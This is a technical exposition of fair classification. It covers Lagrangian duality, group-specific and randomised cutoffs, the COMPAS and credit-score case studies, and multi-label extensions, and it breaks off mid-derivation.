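For fair classification, Zeng and colleagues set φ_0 = 2η − 1 and φ_1 = w. The constant k_1 is then the Lagrange multiplier, and the lemma's rule is the Lagrangian minimiser. The lemma does not say that a suitable constant exists, so they prove this separately. As λ rises, the disparity of the minimiser never increases, and as λ moves away from zero in either direction, the minimiser's risk never falls. If the scores have densities, the disparity also changes without jumps. The best rule therefore uses the λ closest to zero that brings the disparity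 within the tolerance, and a one-dimensional search will find it. (With tied scores the disparity may jump past zero, and the rule then needs a lottery at the cutoff.)

Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove their theorem by showing that the court can improve any fair rule that does not use cutoffs, so they need no multipliers. The easy case is demographic parity, which requires the court to detain the same fraction of each group. The court then prevents the most crime by detaining the riskiest members of each group.

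Predictive equality is harder to handle because swapping defendants can change the false positive rate. Suppose the court detains some people with a 20% risk while releasing others from the same group with a 60% risk. It could release 50 of the low-risk people, 40 of whom would not have offended, and detain 100 of the high-risk people, 40 of whom would not have offended either. The false positive rate stays the same, but the court detains 50 more people in total and 50 more would-be offenders, so utility rises by 50(1 − c). Any fair rule that doesn't use one cutoff for each group allows a swap like this. Since the swap leaves the false positive rate unchanged, the argument also works when the court tolerates a small difference between groups.

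This proof assumes that the scores have a strictly positive density between 0 and 1, so no single score has positive probability and every interval of scores contains some people. This guarantees that deterministic rules can satisfy each fairness measure and that the best rule is unique. Corbett-Davies and colleagues consider the assumption mild because any distribution of scores satisfies it after slight smoothing.

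The exchange argument shows that the best rule consists of cutoffs but does not give their values. With two groups, that would leave two unknowns, but the Lagrangian makes both cutoffs depend on a single λ. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) rewrites the cutoffs in terms of the log-odds that a model produces, so that a user can change the balance between fairness and accuracy after training by adjusting one parameter.

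### Four rules for one population

The table compares the measures using the earlier example of a lender with two groups of equal size. Scores are spread evenly between 0.2 and 1 in group 1 and between 0 and 0.8 in group 0, so 60% of group 1 and 40% of group 0 would repay. Each cell gives the figure for group 1 first.

| Rule | Cutoffs | Acceptance rates | True positive rates | False positive rates | Risk |
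|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cutoff for all | 0.50, 0.50 | 62.5%, 37.5% | 78.1%, 60.9% | 39.1%, 21.9% | 28.75% |
| Demographic parity | 0.60, 0.40 | 50%, 50% | 66.7%, 75.0% | 25.0%, 33.3% | 30.00% |
| Equal opportunity | 0.562, 0.429 | 54.7%, 46.4% | 71.3%, 71.3% | 30.0%, 29.8% | 29.31% |
| Predictive equality | 0.571, 0.438 | 53.6%, 45.3% | 70.2%, 70.0% | 28.7%, 28.7% | 29.31% |

Under demographic parity, the risk equals the dual value of 30% found earlier. Under equal opportunity, the multiplier is about 0.066, and the risk and the dual value are both 29.31%.

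With one cutoff for all, a person in group 1 who would default is almost twice as likely to get a loan as one in group 0. Demographic parity reverses this gap, giving group 0 the higher false positive rate. It also raises the risk by 1.25 percentage points, while equal opportunity and predictive equality each raise it by only 0.56 points. These two measures nearly coincide because the two groups' scores mirror each other, which is a peculiarity of this example.

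The calculations behind the table use only the distribution of scores in each group. Wilms and Heitz prove that these distributions are enough in general to find the best attainable trade-off, whatever method a developer uses to build the classifier. They relate this to the question in US discrimination law of whether a decision-maker could have met its goal with less inequality. If a lender's actual rule has a higher risk than the best rule with the same disparity, there is a less discriminatory alternative that is no less accurate.

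### The cost in Broward County

Corbett-Davies and colleagues based their estimates on data that the news organisation ProPublica had compiled on 3,377 black and white defendants. They counted a defendant as positive if police arrested them for a violent crime within two years. COMPAS scores take only ten values and were not designed for this county, so the researchers trained their own logistic regression on every available feature except race. Their model ranked a random reoffender above a random non-reoffender 75% of the time, compared with 73% for COMPAS. Adding race did not improve the model.

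For each fairness measure, they looked for the cutoffs that would prevent the most violent crime while detaining 30% of defendants, the share that COMPAS rates as medium or high risk. They prove in a separate proposition that fixing the share detained is equivalent to choosing the cost c. In duality terms, c is the multiplier on the number of detentions. They trained the model and set the cutoffs on a random 70% of the data, measured the results on the other 30%, and averaged over 100 such splits.

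They also tested conditional statistical parity, which requires equal detention rates across groups among defendants who are alike in some legitimate respect. They sorted defendants into four bands by number of prior convictions, so each combination of group and band has its own cutoff.

| Measure | Share of detainees who are low-risk | Increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
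| Demographic parity | 17% | 9% |
| Predictive equality | 14% | 7% |
| Conditional statistical parity | 10% | 4% |

Here "low-risk" describes a person the court would have released under a single cutoff for everyone. Under demographic parity, 17 of every 100 detainees are low-risk, and the court releases 17 riskier people in their place. The percentages in the last column are relative to the crime that released defendants would commit under the single cutoff.

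The single cutoff detains black defendants at a higher rate than white defendants, 40% compared with 18%. Among defendants who did not go on to commit a violent crime, the rates are 32% and 14%.

These estimates are for exactly equal detention rates. The lowest achievable risk is a convex function of disparity, so with accurate scores, halving the gap in detention rates would raise risk by at most half as much as closing it. The estimates also depend on a moderately accurate model and on test sets of only about 1,000 people each. The theorem applies to true scores, and errors in estimated scores carry over to the cutoffs. Sharma and colleagues address this by estimating the cutoffs from a finite set of soft labels, which are probabilities instead of yes-or-no outcomes, and study how quickly the resulting risk estimates converge to the true values.

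The labels are also a problem, because the data record arrests, not crimes. If police patrol minority neighbourhoods more heavily, black defendants who offend are more likely to be arrested than white defendants who offend, and the model will underestimate the risk white defendants pose. Corbett-Davies and colleagues argue that this matters less for violent crime, because the racial distribution of people arrested for it is close to the racial distribution of offenders that victims report.

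### Does one cutoff mean one standard?

The drawback of group-dependent cutoffs is that they can treat defendants with the same risk differently. If the court detains white defendants above a risk of 10% and black defendants above 20%, it will detain a white defendant with a 15% risk but release a black defendant with the same risk. Corbett-Davies and colleagues see it as an advantage of the single cutoff that it holds everyone to the same standard. They add that US courts would probably subject race-specific cutoffs to their strictest form of review.

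Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, go further and argue that unequal error rates are poor evidence of discrimination. A false positive rate is an average over everyone above the cutoff, including people far above it, so it depends on each group's risk distribution as well as the cutoff. Economists call this infra-marginality. Even two groups with the same average risk can have different error rates at the same cutoff if more people in one group have very high scores. Camp (2025), in *Algorithmic fairness with monotone likelihood ratios*, shows that the gap is often unavoidable when scores are calibrated, meaning that people with the same score have the same chance of a positive label whichever group they belong to. If the groups have different base rates, and one group makes up a larger share of people at each higher score, their error rates must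 differ, and Camp gives lower bounds on the difference.

Equalising the rates can also hurt people in both groups. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) estimates diabetes risk for 18,000 US patients. Earlier research suggests that screening benefits patients whose risk is above 1.5%. With this cutoff, doctors would screen 93% of Asian patients and 76% of white patients. To screen 85% of each group, they would have to lower the cutoff to about 1% for white patients and raise it to about 2.5% for Asian patients. Some white patients would then have tests that do more harm than good, while some Asian patients would miss tests that would help them. The argument is strong for screening, where the harms and benefits both fall on the patient and there is no shortage of tests. It applies less directly to detention, which harms the defendant for the benefit of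 other people.

In the later, expanded version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) conclude that common fairness constraints typically lead to strongly Pareto dominated policies, meaning that some other policy does better on every goal under consideration. This is compatible with the optimality theorem, because a rule can have the lowest possible risk for its disparity and still do worse than another rule on outcomes that neither risk nor disparity measures.

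The main reply is that equal cutoffs do not guarantee equal treatment, because the scores may be unfair. Corbett-Davies and colleagues give an example in which 20% of both black and white defendants would reoffend, and the court detains anyone with a risk above 30%. A malicious official uses prior arrests to sort black defendants into groups with risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but ignores prior arrests for white defendants and gives them all a score of 20%. The scores are calibrated and the cutoff is the same for everyone, yet the court detains the riskiest black defendants and no white defendants. Banks that practised redlining did something similar when they judged minority applicants by their neighbourhood and ignored their individual finances.

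*Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, an article in the *Virginia Law Review*, defends the use of error rates on different grounds. It starts from the dispute over COMPAS. ProPublica objected that the tool wrongly labelled black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Northpointe, which owned it, answered that a given score meant the same thing for both groups; in Broward County, 60% of white defendants and 61% of black defendants with a score of seven reoffended. According to the article, Northpointe's measure concerns what to believe about a defendant, while fairness is a matter of how we treat them. It holds that unequal error rates give us reason to suspect that the data are biased or that the algorithm is compounding an earlier injustice, though they are not unfair in themselves.

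This claim is weaker than the claim that error rates must be equal. It supports investigating the scores before relying on a single cutoff, but it does not justify imposing equal error rates as a constraint. Both the article and Corbett-Davies and colleagues recommend making the scores more accurate, which reduces errors for everyone. Corbett-Davies and colleagues also suggest detaining fewer people overall, or replacing jail with community supervision so that each mistake does less harm.

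The argument for a single cutoff does not apply to some decisions. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that a bank might use different lending standards to improve the long-run distribution of wealth, and that a university might use different admissions standards because a diverse class benefits all its students. In both cases, the value of accepting one person depends on more than that person's score, so a utility that adds up separate decisions omits part of that value.

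### Several sensitive attributes

A rule can treat defendants fairly by race, sex and age separately and still be very unfair to some combinations of these attributes. For example, suppose an employer has equal numbers of black women, black men, white women and white men as applicants, and accepts all the white women and black men but nobody else. The employer then accepts half of the applicants of each race and each sex, but no black women or white men. This rule satisfies independent fairness, which applies to each attribute separately, but violates intersectional fairness, which applies to every combination of attributes.

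Yang and colleagues treat each combination of attributes as a separate group with its own multiplier. If the decision-maker knows everyone's attributes, the optimal rule again has one cutoff per subgroup. This holds for all the measures discussed here and for accuracy parity, which requires equal error rates. Demographic parity has the simplest formula, which Zeng and colleagues derive for any number of groups. The cutoff for group a is 1/2 + λ_a/(2p_a), and the multipliers λ_a add up to zero. With two groups, they are λ and −λ, as before.

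The theory extends easily, but the multipliers become harder to find. Yang and colleagues used a grid search in their experiments on COMPAS and on Adult, a dataset for predicting income. A full grid with ten values for each of eight subgroups would have 100 million combinations. They mention solving the dual problem instead, which needs no grid because the dual function is concave for any number of multipliers. In most comparisons, their methods gave a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness than earlier ones, most clearly when the classifier could not use the sensitive attributes. They warn that with many attributes some subgroups contain very few people, which makes scores for those subgroups hard to estimate.

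Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, start from an existing model instead of searching for multipliers. They work out which pairs of true and false positive rates the model's scores can achieve in each group. For linear fairness measures, choosing the best pair for every group is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly even with many groups and several constraints. They then achieve the chosen rates by applying cutoffs to the scores, mixing cutoffs at random where necessary. In tests on COMPAS and on ACSIncome, another income dataset, the method approximately satisfied several fairness measures at once while changing few of the original model's decisions. They caution that in small samples the estimated cutoffs can be very sensitive to noise, and that sometimes no rule appears to satisfy the constraints.

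## Scores with ties: a lottery at the cutoff

The theorem behind the court's cutoffs assumes that no single score has positive probability. Real risk tools rarely satisfy this. COMPAS, for example, sorts defendants into ten scores. Suppose that 20% of a group score 8 or more and 30% score 7 or more. The court cannot detain exactly 25% of the group using a cutoff alone, because lowering the cutoff from 8 to 7 adds another 10% of the group at once. It can reach 25% by detaining everyone who scores 8 or more and a randomly chosen half of those who score 7.

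The duality gap is zero when the court may use any randomised rule. With ties, deterministic rules can do worse, and the size of the loss depends on how many people share a score. Assume the court knows only a person's group and score. People in the same group with the same score then form a cell, and a deterministic rule must make the same decision for everyone in it.

### Three cells and a gap of 1/8

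*On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (Agarwal and Deshpande, 2022) gives an example small enough to solve by hand. A lender has applicants from two groups of equal size. Everyone in group 1 has a score of 3/4. In group 0, half the people have a score of 1/2 and the other half 0.

Let u be the probability of accepting someone in group 1, v the probability for people in group 0 with a score of 1/2, and z the probability for people in group 0 with a score of 0. Then

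D(f) = u − (v + z)/2 and R(f) = 1/2 − u/4 + z/4.

The risk does not depend on v, since accepting and refusing are equally likely to be wrong at a score of 1/2.

A deterministic rule accepts all of group 1 or none of it. Demographic parity then forces the same choice on group 0, so the lender must accept everybody or nobody. Either way, the risk is 1/2. A randomised rule can accept half of group 1 by coin toss, everyone in group 0 with a score of 1/2, and nobody with a score of 0. Both acceptance rates are then 1/2, and the risk falls to 3/8.

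The dual function shows that no fair rule can improve on this. The Lagrangian is

L(f,λ) = 1/2 + (λ − 1/4)u − (λ/2)v + (1/4 − λ/2)z.

Each probability has its own coefficient, so the lender minimises L by accepting the cells with negative coefficients. The coefficients change sign at multiplier values of 1/4, 0 and 1/2, so the dual function has four straight pieces.

| Price λ | Whom the minimiser accepts | Disparity | g(λ) |
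|---|---|---|---|
| below 0 | group 1 | 1 | 1/4 + λ |
| 0 to 1/4 | group 1, and group 0 with score 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 + λ/2 |
| 1/4 to 1/2 | group 0 with score 1/2 | −1/2 | 1/2 − λ/2 |
| above 1/2 | all of group 0 | −1 | 3/4 − λ |

The dual function reaches its maximum of 3/8 at λ = 1/4. The lottery's risk is also 3/8, so the lottery is optimal by weak duality. The best deterministic rule has a risk of 1/2, so the gap for deterministic rules is 1/8.

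The peak is a kink, where the slope jumps from 1/2 to −1/2. Two deterministic rules minimise the Lagrangian there, and they differ only on group 1. One accepts the whole group and has a disparity of +1/2, while the other rejects the whole group and has a disparity of −1/2. The lottery is the average of these two rules. The two fair deterministic rules have a Lagrangian of 1/2 at every multiplier, so the lender would never choose them by minimising it.

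### Cutoffs by population mass

A cutoff can specify what fraction of a group to accept instead of a minimum score. Agarwal and Deshpande sort the cells in each group from the highest score to the lowest and accept the top fraction r. If the boundary falls inside a cell, they accept just enough people from that cell at random to reach r. This satisfies demographic parity for any r. It is also the best fair rule with that acceptance rate, because no other choice of people would raise the average score of those accepted, so the lender only has to choose r.

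Raising r slightly accepts the next people on each group's list. If their average score across the population is S, the risk changes by 1 − 2S per unit of r. S stays the same until one of the lists reaches the end of a cell, so the risk consists of straight segments. At the end of a cell, S drops because the next cell has a lower score, and the slope of the risk rises. Since the slope never falls as r increases, the risk is convex in r.

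In the example, when r is below 1/2, half of the next people come from group 1, with a score of 3/4, and half from group 0, with a score of 1/2. Their average score is 5/8 and the slope is −1/4. When r is above 1/2, only people with a score of 0 are left in group 0, so the average is 3/8 and the slope is +1/4. The risk therefore falls from 1/2 at r = 0 to 3/8 at r = 1/2, then rises back to 1/2 at r = 1.

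A convex function made of straight segments has a minimum at one of its corners, so Agarwal and Deshpande conclude that the lender needs to compare only the corners. For two groups and a tool with ten scores, there are at most 20 acceptance rates to compare, including 0 and 1. At every corner, at least one group needs no lottery because its last accepted cell is accepted in full. With two groups, therefore, at most one cell needs a lottery. The same reasoning works for predictive equality if r is the false positive rate, and for equal opportunity if r is the true positive rate.

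The data can also be randomised, instead of the classifier. Agarwal and Deshpande consider a regulator who wants to release data on which nobody can train an unfair classifier. They construct a randomised version of the data on which every classifier satisfies the chosen fairness measure. The best of them is as accurate as the best randomised fair rule on the original data.

### Counting the coin flips

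With several constraints, we can use linear programming to bound the number of cells that need a lottery. Suppose the lender chooses acceptance probabilities for n cells, subject to m fairness constraints. The risk and the disparities are both linear in these probabilities, so some optimal choice is a vertex, or corner, of the set of permitted choices. At a vertex, n independent constraints hold exactly, and at most m of them are fairness constraints. Each of the others fixes one cell's probability at 0 or 1, so at most m cells need a lottery. That means at most three cells for demographic parity across four groups, and at most two for equalised odds with two groups.

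If the number of split cells is bounded, splitting them matters less as the cells get smaller. Suppose the constraint is demographic parity between two groups and one cell is split. If the lender accepts or refuses that whole cell instead, the group's acceptance rate changes by less than the cell's share of the group. Both of these deterministic rules minimise the Lagrangian at the optimal multiplier, and their disparities lie on opposite sides of zero, so at least one of them has a risk no higher than the fair lottery's. In the example, this is the rule that accepts all of group 1, which has a risk of only 1/4.

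A lender who tolerates a disparity as large as one cell's share of its group can thus use a deterministic rule that is at least as accurate as the fair lottery. A lottery allowed the same disparity could be more accurate, but only by the size of the multiplier times that disparity, so its advantage shrinks as the cells get smaller.

This can fail for exact equality, however small the cells are. Suppose group 1 consists of 1,000 equal cells and group 0 of 1,001. A deterministic rule accepts k/1,000 of group 1 and j/1,001 of group 0, and these fractions are equal only when both are 0 or both are 1. The lender must again accept everybody or nobody, although it could match any acceptance rate in one group to within 0.05 percentage points in the other.

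### What a tolerance changes

A tolerance does not always help deterministic rules. Suppose the lender with three cells is allowed a disparity of up to ε in either direction. For ε below 1/2, the best lottery accepts a fraction 1/2 + ε of group 1, and its risk falls to 3/8 − ε/4. Every deterministic rule other than accepting everybody or nobody has a disparity of at least 1/2, so the best deterministic risk stays at 1/2. The gap between the two risks widens to 1/8 + ε/4, which is nearly 1/4 when ε is just below 1/2. At ε = 1/2 the lender may accept all of group 1 and everyone in group 0 with a score of 1/2. This rule is optimal even without a constraint, so the gap drops to zero.

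*A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Debiasing Trained Machine Learning Models* (Alabdulmohsin and Lucic, 2021) gives an example in which the optimal fair rule needs a lottery even though fairness doesn't reduce accuracy. Group 1 makes up 7/12 of the population, and 4/7 of its members have a score of 1/2 while the rest have a score of 0. In group 0, 2/5 have a score of 1 and the rest have a score of 0. Without a constraint, the lender accepts everyone with a score of 1, refuses everyone with a score of 0, and can either accept or refuse each person with a score of 1/2. Its risk is 1/6 whichever it chooses.

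Demographic parity requires the lender to also accept 2/5 of group 1, which means accepting 7/10 of the people with a score of 1/2. The risk remains 1/6, so the optimal multiplier is zero. The best deterministic rule with exact parity refuses everyone and has an error rate of 1/3. Accepting everyone with a score of 1/2 would leave a disparity of 4/7 − 2/5 = 12/70, or about 0.17. Alabdulmohsin and Lucic note that randomisation is necessary for any tolerance below this value. At or above it, a deterministic rule is enough.

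### Randomised cutoffs in general

*Fair Classification via Unconstrained Optimization* (Alabdulmohsin, 2020) extends the theorem about group cutoffs to populations with ties. The best fair rule accepts people above their group's cutoff, refuses people below it, and accepts people exactly at the cutoff with a fixed probability. The theorem requires only that accepting everyone with some probability strictly between 0 and 1 would satisfy the constraint, so scores need not have a density. This condition holds because a coin toss for every applicant equalises all the rates considered here.

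The proof adds a small penalty, (γ/2)E[f²], to the risk. For any value of the multiplier, the Lagrangian then has a single minimiser, whose acceptance probability rises linearly from 0 to 1 across a narrow band of scores. Slater's condition gives strong duality, and as γ shrinks to zero, the band narrows until only people at the cutoff face a lottery. Alabdulmohsin states the result for any weight w, but the proof's final formula compares 2η − 1 with a multiple of w. That gives one cutoff per group when w is constant within the group, as under demographic parity, or linear in the score, as under equal opportunity and predictive equality. An arbitrary weight could give people in the same group different cutoffs.

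Alabdulmohsin and Lucic turn the proof into an algorithm by keeping γ above zero. The algorithm takes the scores from a trained model and adjusts each group's multipliers by stochastic gradient descent on the dual problem, without retraining the model. In their tests on standard datasets, it beat earlier methods that adjust a finished model and performed about as well as methods that change the training.

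A drawback of the band is that people near the cutoff face a lottery even if they are not tied with anyone at it. The bound on the extra risk contains a term 2γ, which shrinks as the band narrows, and a term 8(2 + 1/γ)/N^(1/3), which shrinks as the band widens. Here N is the number of examples used to fit the cutoffs. With γ = 0.01, the value in Alabdulmohsin's earlier experiments, and a million examples, the second term is about 8. Since no risk exceeds 1, the bound shows that the method converges eventually but gives no useful guarantee at this sample size.

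Ties can make a lottery worthwhile even without a fairness constraint. Singh and Khim (2021), in *Optimal Binary Classification Beyond Accuracy*, consider every performance measure that depends only on the rates of true and false positives and negatives and never gets worse when a rule corrects a mistake. They prove that for any rule, some randomised cutoff does at least as well. A randomised cutoff accepts everyone who scores above t, rejects everyone who scores below t, and accepts people who score exactly t with probability p. The theorem makes no assumption about the population, whereas earlier results either assumed continuous scores or used a mixture of two cutoffs. The proof reduces the problem to the Neyman–Pearson problem.

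A lottery cannot reduce the error rate when nothing constrains the rule, because the error rate is linear in f. Many other measures are not linear, and a lottery can improve some of them. In one of Singh and Khim's examples, the measure is the share of true positives times the share of true negatives, and a third of the population has each of the scores 0, 1/2 and 1. Accepting everyone who scores 1/2, or refusing them all, gives 1/6. Accepting each of them with probability 1/2 gives 25/144, about 4% higher.

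In Singh and Khim's example, this advantage depends on the rule using only the score, although they attribute it to randomisation. The feature x is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and everyone in the middle third has the score 1/2. A deterministic rule that accepts everyone with x above 1/2 splits the tied people in half, as Lyapunov's theorem allows, and also achieves 25/144.

Lotteries also have practical drawbacks. Agarwal and Deshpande note that the same person may get different decisions on different occasions. Singh and Khim add that randomised classifiers are harder to explain and debug, and that a user could query one repeatedly until it gives the desired answer. These objections are serious in the three-cell example, where the lottery decides the outcome for half the population, and replacing it with a fixed rule becomes a separate problem.

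### More than two labels

Ties also arise when a classifier has to choose among several labels, such as five income bands. The rule then gives each person a probability for every label. As mentioned earlier, Zhang and colleagues proved that some optimal rule randomises only among labels that tie at the optimal multipliers. When the rule knows the group, their adjusted score for label i under demographic parity is, after rescaling,

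β_i(x,a) = η_i(x,a) − λ_{i,a}/p_a + Σ_b λ_{i,b}.

Here η_i is the true probability of label i, and λ_{i,a} is the multiplier on the difference between group a's rate for that label and the overall rate. A positive multiplier lowers the label's score in that group. The last term sums the multipliers over all groups, so it is the same for everyone. The rule picks the label with the highest adjusted score and may use a lottery only if several labels tie for the highest.

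The vertex argument still limits how many cells need a lottery. Each cell's probabilities must sum to 1, so at least one label in each cell has positive probability. At a vertex, each independent fairness constraint allows at most one more positive probability, and so at most one more lottery. With five labels and five groups, demographic parity imposes 4 × 4 = 16 independent equalities, so at most 16 cells need a lottery.

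The adjusted scores determine which labels tie, but not the odds of each lottery. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by subtracting τ times the entropy of the rule from the risk. Entropy measures how evenly a rule spreads its probability over the labels, so this term slightly rewards randomising. The optimal rule is then a softmax, which chooses label i with probability proportional to exp(β_i/τ). The multipliers determine every probability, and the dual function has no kinks. The softmax rule's risk exceeds that of the best rule without the entropy term by at most τ log m, where m is now the number of labels, because entropy lies between 0 and log m.

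In the three-cell example, the multiplier stays at 1/4 for every τ. With τ = 0.1, the softmax accepts half of group 1, 99.3% of group 0 members with a score of 1/2, and 0.7% of those with a score of 0. Both groups have an acceptance rate of exactly 1/2. The risk rises only from 37.5% to 37.7%, far less than the 6.9 points the bound allows, but the lender now accepts a small fraction of the people who are certain to default.

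When large cells tie, a softmax with a small τ is not nearly deterministic, and choosing the label with the highest probability does not make it fully deterministic, contrary to what Zhang and colleagues remark. In the example, group 1's acceptance probability stays at 1/2 however small τ is, and any fixed decision for the group brings back a disparity of 1/2 in one direction or the other.

The experiments tested two algorithms based on this theory, one that changes the training and one that adjusts a finished model. Neither requires a person's group at decision time. The training algorithm uses the groups recorded in the training data, while the adjustment algorithm uses an extra model that estimates how likely a person is to belong to each group. The tests used four datasets, with 60% of the data for training and 40% for testing.

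| Dataset | Size | Labels | Groups | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | over 45,000 people | 2 | gender | logistic regression |
| ENEM (Brazilian entrance exams) | about 1.4 million students | 5 | race | two-layer network |
| ACSIncome | 1,664,500 people | 5 | race (5 groups) | one-layer network |
| CelebA (photographs of faces) | about 200,000 images | 4 | age | ResNet-10 |

Zhang and colleagues compared the training algorithm with four earlier methods and the adjustment algorithm with three, and plotted accuracy against disparity with 90% confidence intervals. Overall, their methods balanced the two better, most clearly for the training algorithm. Enforcing fairness usually reduced accuracy, but under equalised odds on Adult it sometimes increased it. This cannot happen to a classifier that already has the lowest possible risk, so the original model must have had a higher risk than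 that.

They also combined the two algorithms on ENEM and ACSIncome, training until the disparity under demographic parity fell below 0.1 or 0.05 and then adjusting the trained model. The results mostly fell between those of each algorithm alone.

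## Credit scores under equalised odds: randomising between two cutoffs

Equalised odds requires every group to have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate. With two groups and one cutoff for each, the lender chooses two numbers that must satisfy two equations. Usually few or no pairs of cutoffs do, apart from those that accept everybody or nobody. With four groups, there are four cutoffs and six equations. Randomising between two cutoffs within a group gives the lender more freedom, and may be necessary even if no two applicants have the same score.

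The lender with evenly spread scores does not need to randomise. Cutoffs of 0.567 for group 1 and 0.433 for group 0 give both groups a true positive rate of 70.7% and a false positive rate of 29.3%, and the risk is 29.31%. Fixed cutoffs are enough here because the two groups' scores mirror each other, which is not true of real credit scores.

### The region under an ROC curve

Hardt and colleagues solve the general problem graphically. For each group, they plot the false positive rate F on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate T on the vertical axis. As the lender lowers the group's cutoff, the point (F, T) moves from (0, 0), where the lender accepts nobody, to (1, 1), where it accepts everybody. This path is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Accepting people at random gives a point on the diagonal T = F, and the better the score predicts repayment, the further the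 curve rises above the diagonal.

The slope of the curve at a cutoff is the share of people who would repay that have that score, divided by the share of people who would default that have it. For the true score, this ratio falls as the cutoff falls, so the curve gets flatter from left to right, and a straight line between two of its points never rises above it. A lender who chooses at random between two cutoffs can reach any point on the line between their points on the curve, and these lines fill the region between the curve and the diagonal. This rule accepts everyone above the higher cutoff, refuses everyone below the lower one, and accepts people in between with a fixed probability.

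The ROC curve of an estimated score may not be concave. Randomising between cutoffs fills in the gaps, so the achievable region is the convex hull of the curve. If the lender has only a model's yes-or-no answers, the region shrinks to a parallelogram with corners at (0, 0), (1, 1), the model's own point and the point for the reversed answers. For two groups, finding the best rule is then a linear program whose four unknowns are the probabilities of acceptance after a "yes" and after a "no" in each group.

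Equalised odds puts every group at the same point, so that point must lie in every group's region. The upper boundary of the shared region is the lowest of the groups' curves at each value of F. At a common point the risk is

R = P(Y = 0)F + P(Y = 1)(1 − T),

so rules with equal risk lie on a straight line of slope P(Y = 0)/P(Y = 1). The lender moves this line towards the top left until it is about to leave the shared region. If the last point it touches is one where all the curves cross, each group can use a single cutoff. If only one group's curve passes through that point, the other groups have to reach a point strictly inside their own regions, and no single cutoff can do that.

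The lender can do equally well using only the true score and group. Suppose a fair rule also uses other features. For each applicant, the lender could discard those features, pick a random person with the same score and group, and apply the old rule to that person's features. Given the true score and group, the other features contain no information about repayment, so the risk and both error rates stay the same. Hardt and colleagues also show that, for losses between 0 and 1, using an estimated score increases the expected loss by at most 2√2 times the largest error that the estimate causes in any group's true or false positive rate at any cutoff.

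### An example without ties

Take two groups of equal size, and suppose that half of each group would repay. The curves are

- T = 1 − (1 − F)² for group 0,
- T = 1 − (1 − F)⁴ for group 1.

Scores have no atoms in either group, but they predict repayment better in group 1. If each group's cutoff accepts half of the people who would default, it accepts 94% of those who would repay in group 1 but only 75% in group 0.

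| Rule | Group 0: F, T | Group 1: F, T | Group 0 error | Group 1 error | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 50%, 75% | 37.0%, 84.3% | 37.5% | 26.4% | 31.9% |
| Equal opportunity | 56.1%, 80.8% | 33.8%, 80.8% | 37.7% | 26.5% | 32.1% |
| Equalised odds | 50%, 75% | 50%, 75% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 37.5% |

Group 0's curve is lower everywhere, so it is the boundary of the shared region. The lines of equal risk have slope 1, and the best one touches this curve at F = 1/2, T = 3/4. This is also group 0's best point without the constraint, so its rule doesn't change. Group 1 has to move to the same point, which is well below its own curve.

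One way to reach (1/2, 3/4) is to use the line from (1, 1) through that point, which meets group 1's curve again where (1 − F)³ = 1/2, at F ≈ 0.206 and T ≈ 0.603. The slope of the curve there is 2, so people at that cutoff are twice as likely to repay as to default, and their score is 2/3. The lender accepts everyone in group 1 with probability 0.37 and otherwise uses the cutoff of 2/3. Everyone with a score above 2/3 gets a loan. The other 60% of the group have a 37% chance of getting one, whether their score is 0.65 or almost zero.

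Other lines through the same point give other pairs of cutoffs with the same error rates. Hardt and colleagues choose the pair with the fewest people between the cutoffs.

### The cost of fairness in US credit scores

Hardt and colleagues applied their method to 301,536 TransUnion TransRisk scores from 2003, which range from 300 to 850. A person counted as defaulting if any of their accounts went unpaid for 90 days or more during the following 18 to 24 months. The four groups were Asian, white non-Hispanic, Hispanic and black.

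US lenders commonly require a score of 620 for their best rates, and people with that score have an 18% chance of defaulting on some account. The study therefore assumes a lender who breaks even when 82% of borrowers do not default, so c = 0.82 in the earlier notation. A wrongful acceptance then costs about 4.6 times as much as a wrongful refusal.

| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| The most profitable cutoff for each group | 100% |
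| One cutoff for all (race-blind) | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

Equal opportunity gives up 7.2% of the profit, less than a quarter of what demographic parity gives up. Equalised odds costs almost three times as much as equal opportunity because the score predicts default most accurately for white applicants, but the lender must use a pair of error rates that the score can achieve in all four groups. Under the race-blind rule, black applicants who would not default find it much harder to get a loan than such applicants in other groups. Demographic parity reverses this. Equalised odds makes lending more cautious, so applicants in every group who would not default find it slightly harder to get a loan.

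These figures come from each group's distribution of scores and default rates, which the study treats as exact. They also depend on the definition of default. The chance of defaulting on a particular new loan is much lower, around 2% for someone with a score of 620. Hardt and colleagues chose the broader definition partly because it makes the differences between the measures easier to see.

Small, Sokol and colleagues (2023), in *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds*, repeated the exercise with accuracy in place of profit. They found these rules, on a shorter scale of scores:

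| Group | Lower cutoff | Upper cutoff | Chance of a loan between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 25 | 50 | 50% |
| Black | 23.5 | 85 | 97.2% |
| Asian | 35.5 | 49 | 72.8% |
| Hispanic | 30 | 30 | no lottery |

The Hispanic group has the lowest curve at the chosen point, so it keeps a single cutoff. When Small and colleagues divided the COMPAS defendants by race and sex, black men were the only one of the four groups with a single cutoff. (They describe the best common point as the one closest to perfect classification at F = 0, T = 1. That need not be the point with the lowest risk. In the example with two curves, it gives an error of 37.9% instead of 37.5%.)

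### The multipliers cancel one group's loss

The dual problem shows why so many different lotteries are equally good. With a multiplier for each rate, the Lagrangian is

L = p_{0,0}F_0 + p_{0,1}(1 − T_0) + p_{1,0}F_1 + p_{1,1}(1 − T_1) + λ_F(F_1 − F_0) + λ_T(T_1 − T_0).

Collecting the terms for group 1 gives

(p_{1,0} + λ_F)F_1 − (p_{1,1} − λ_T)T_1 + p_{1,1}.

Strong duality holds for randomised rules, so the best fair rule must minimise L at the optimal multipliers. Suppose its point is strictly inside group 1's region. The lender can then move (F_1, T_1) a little in any direction. If either coefficient were nonzero, some small move would lower L, so both must be zero:

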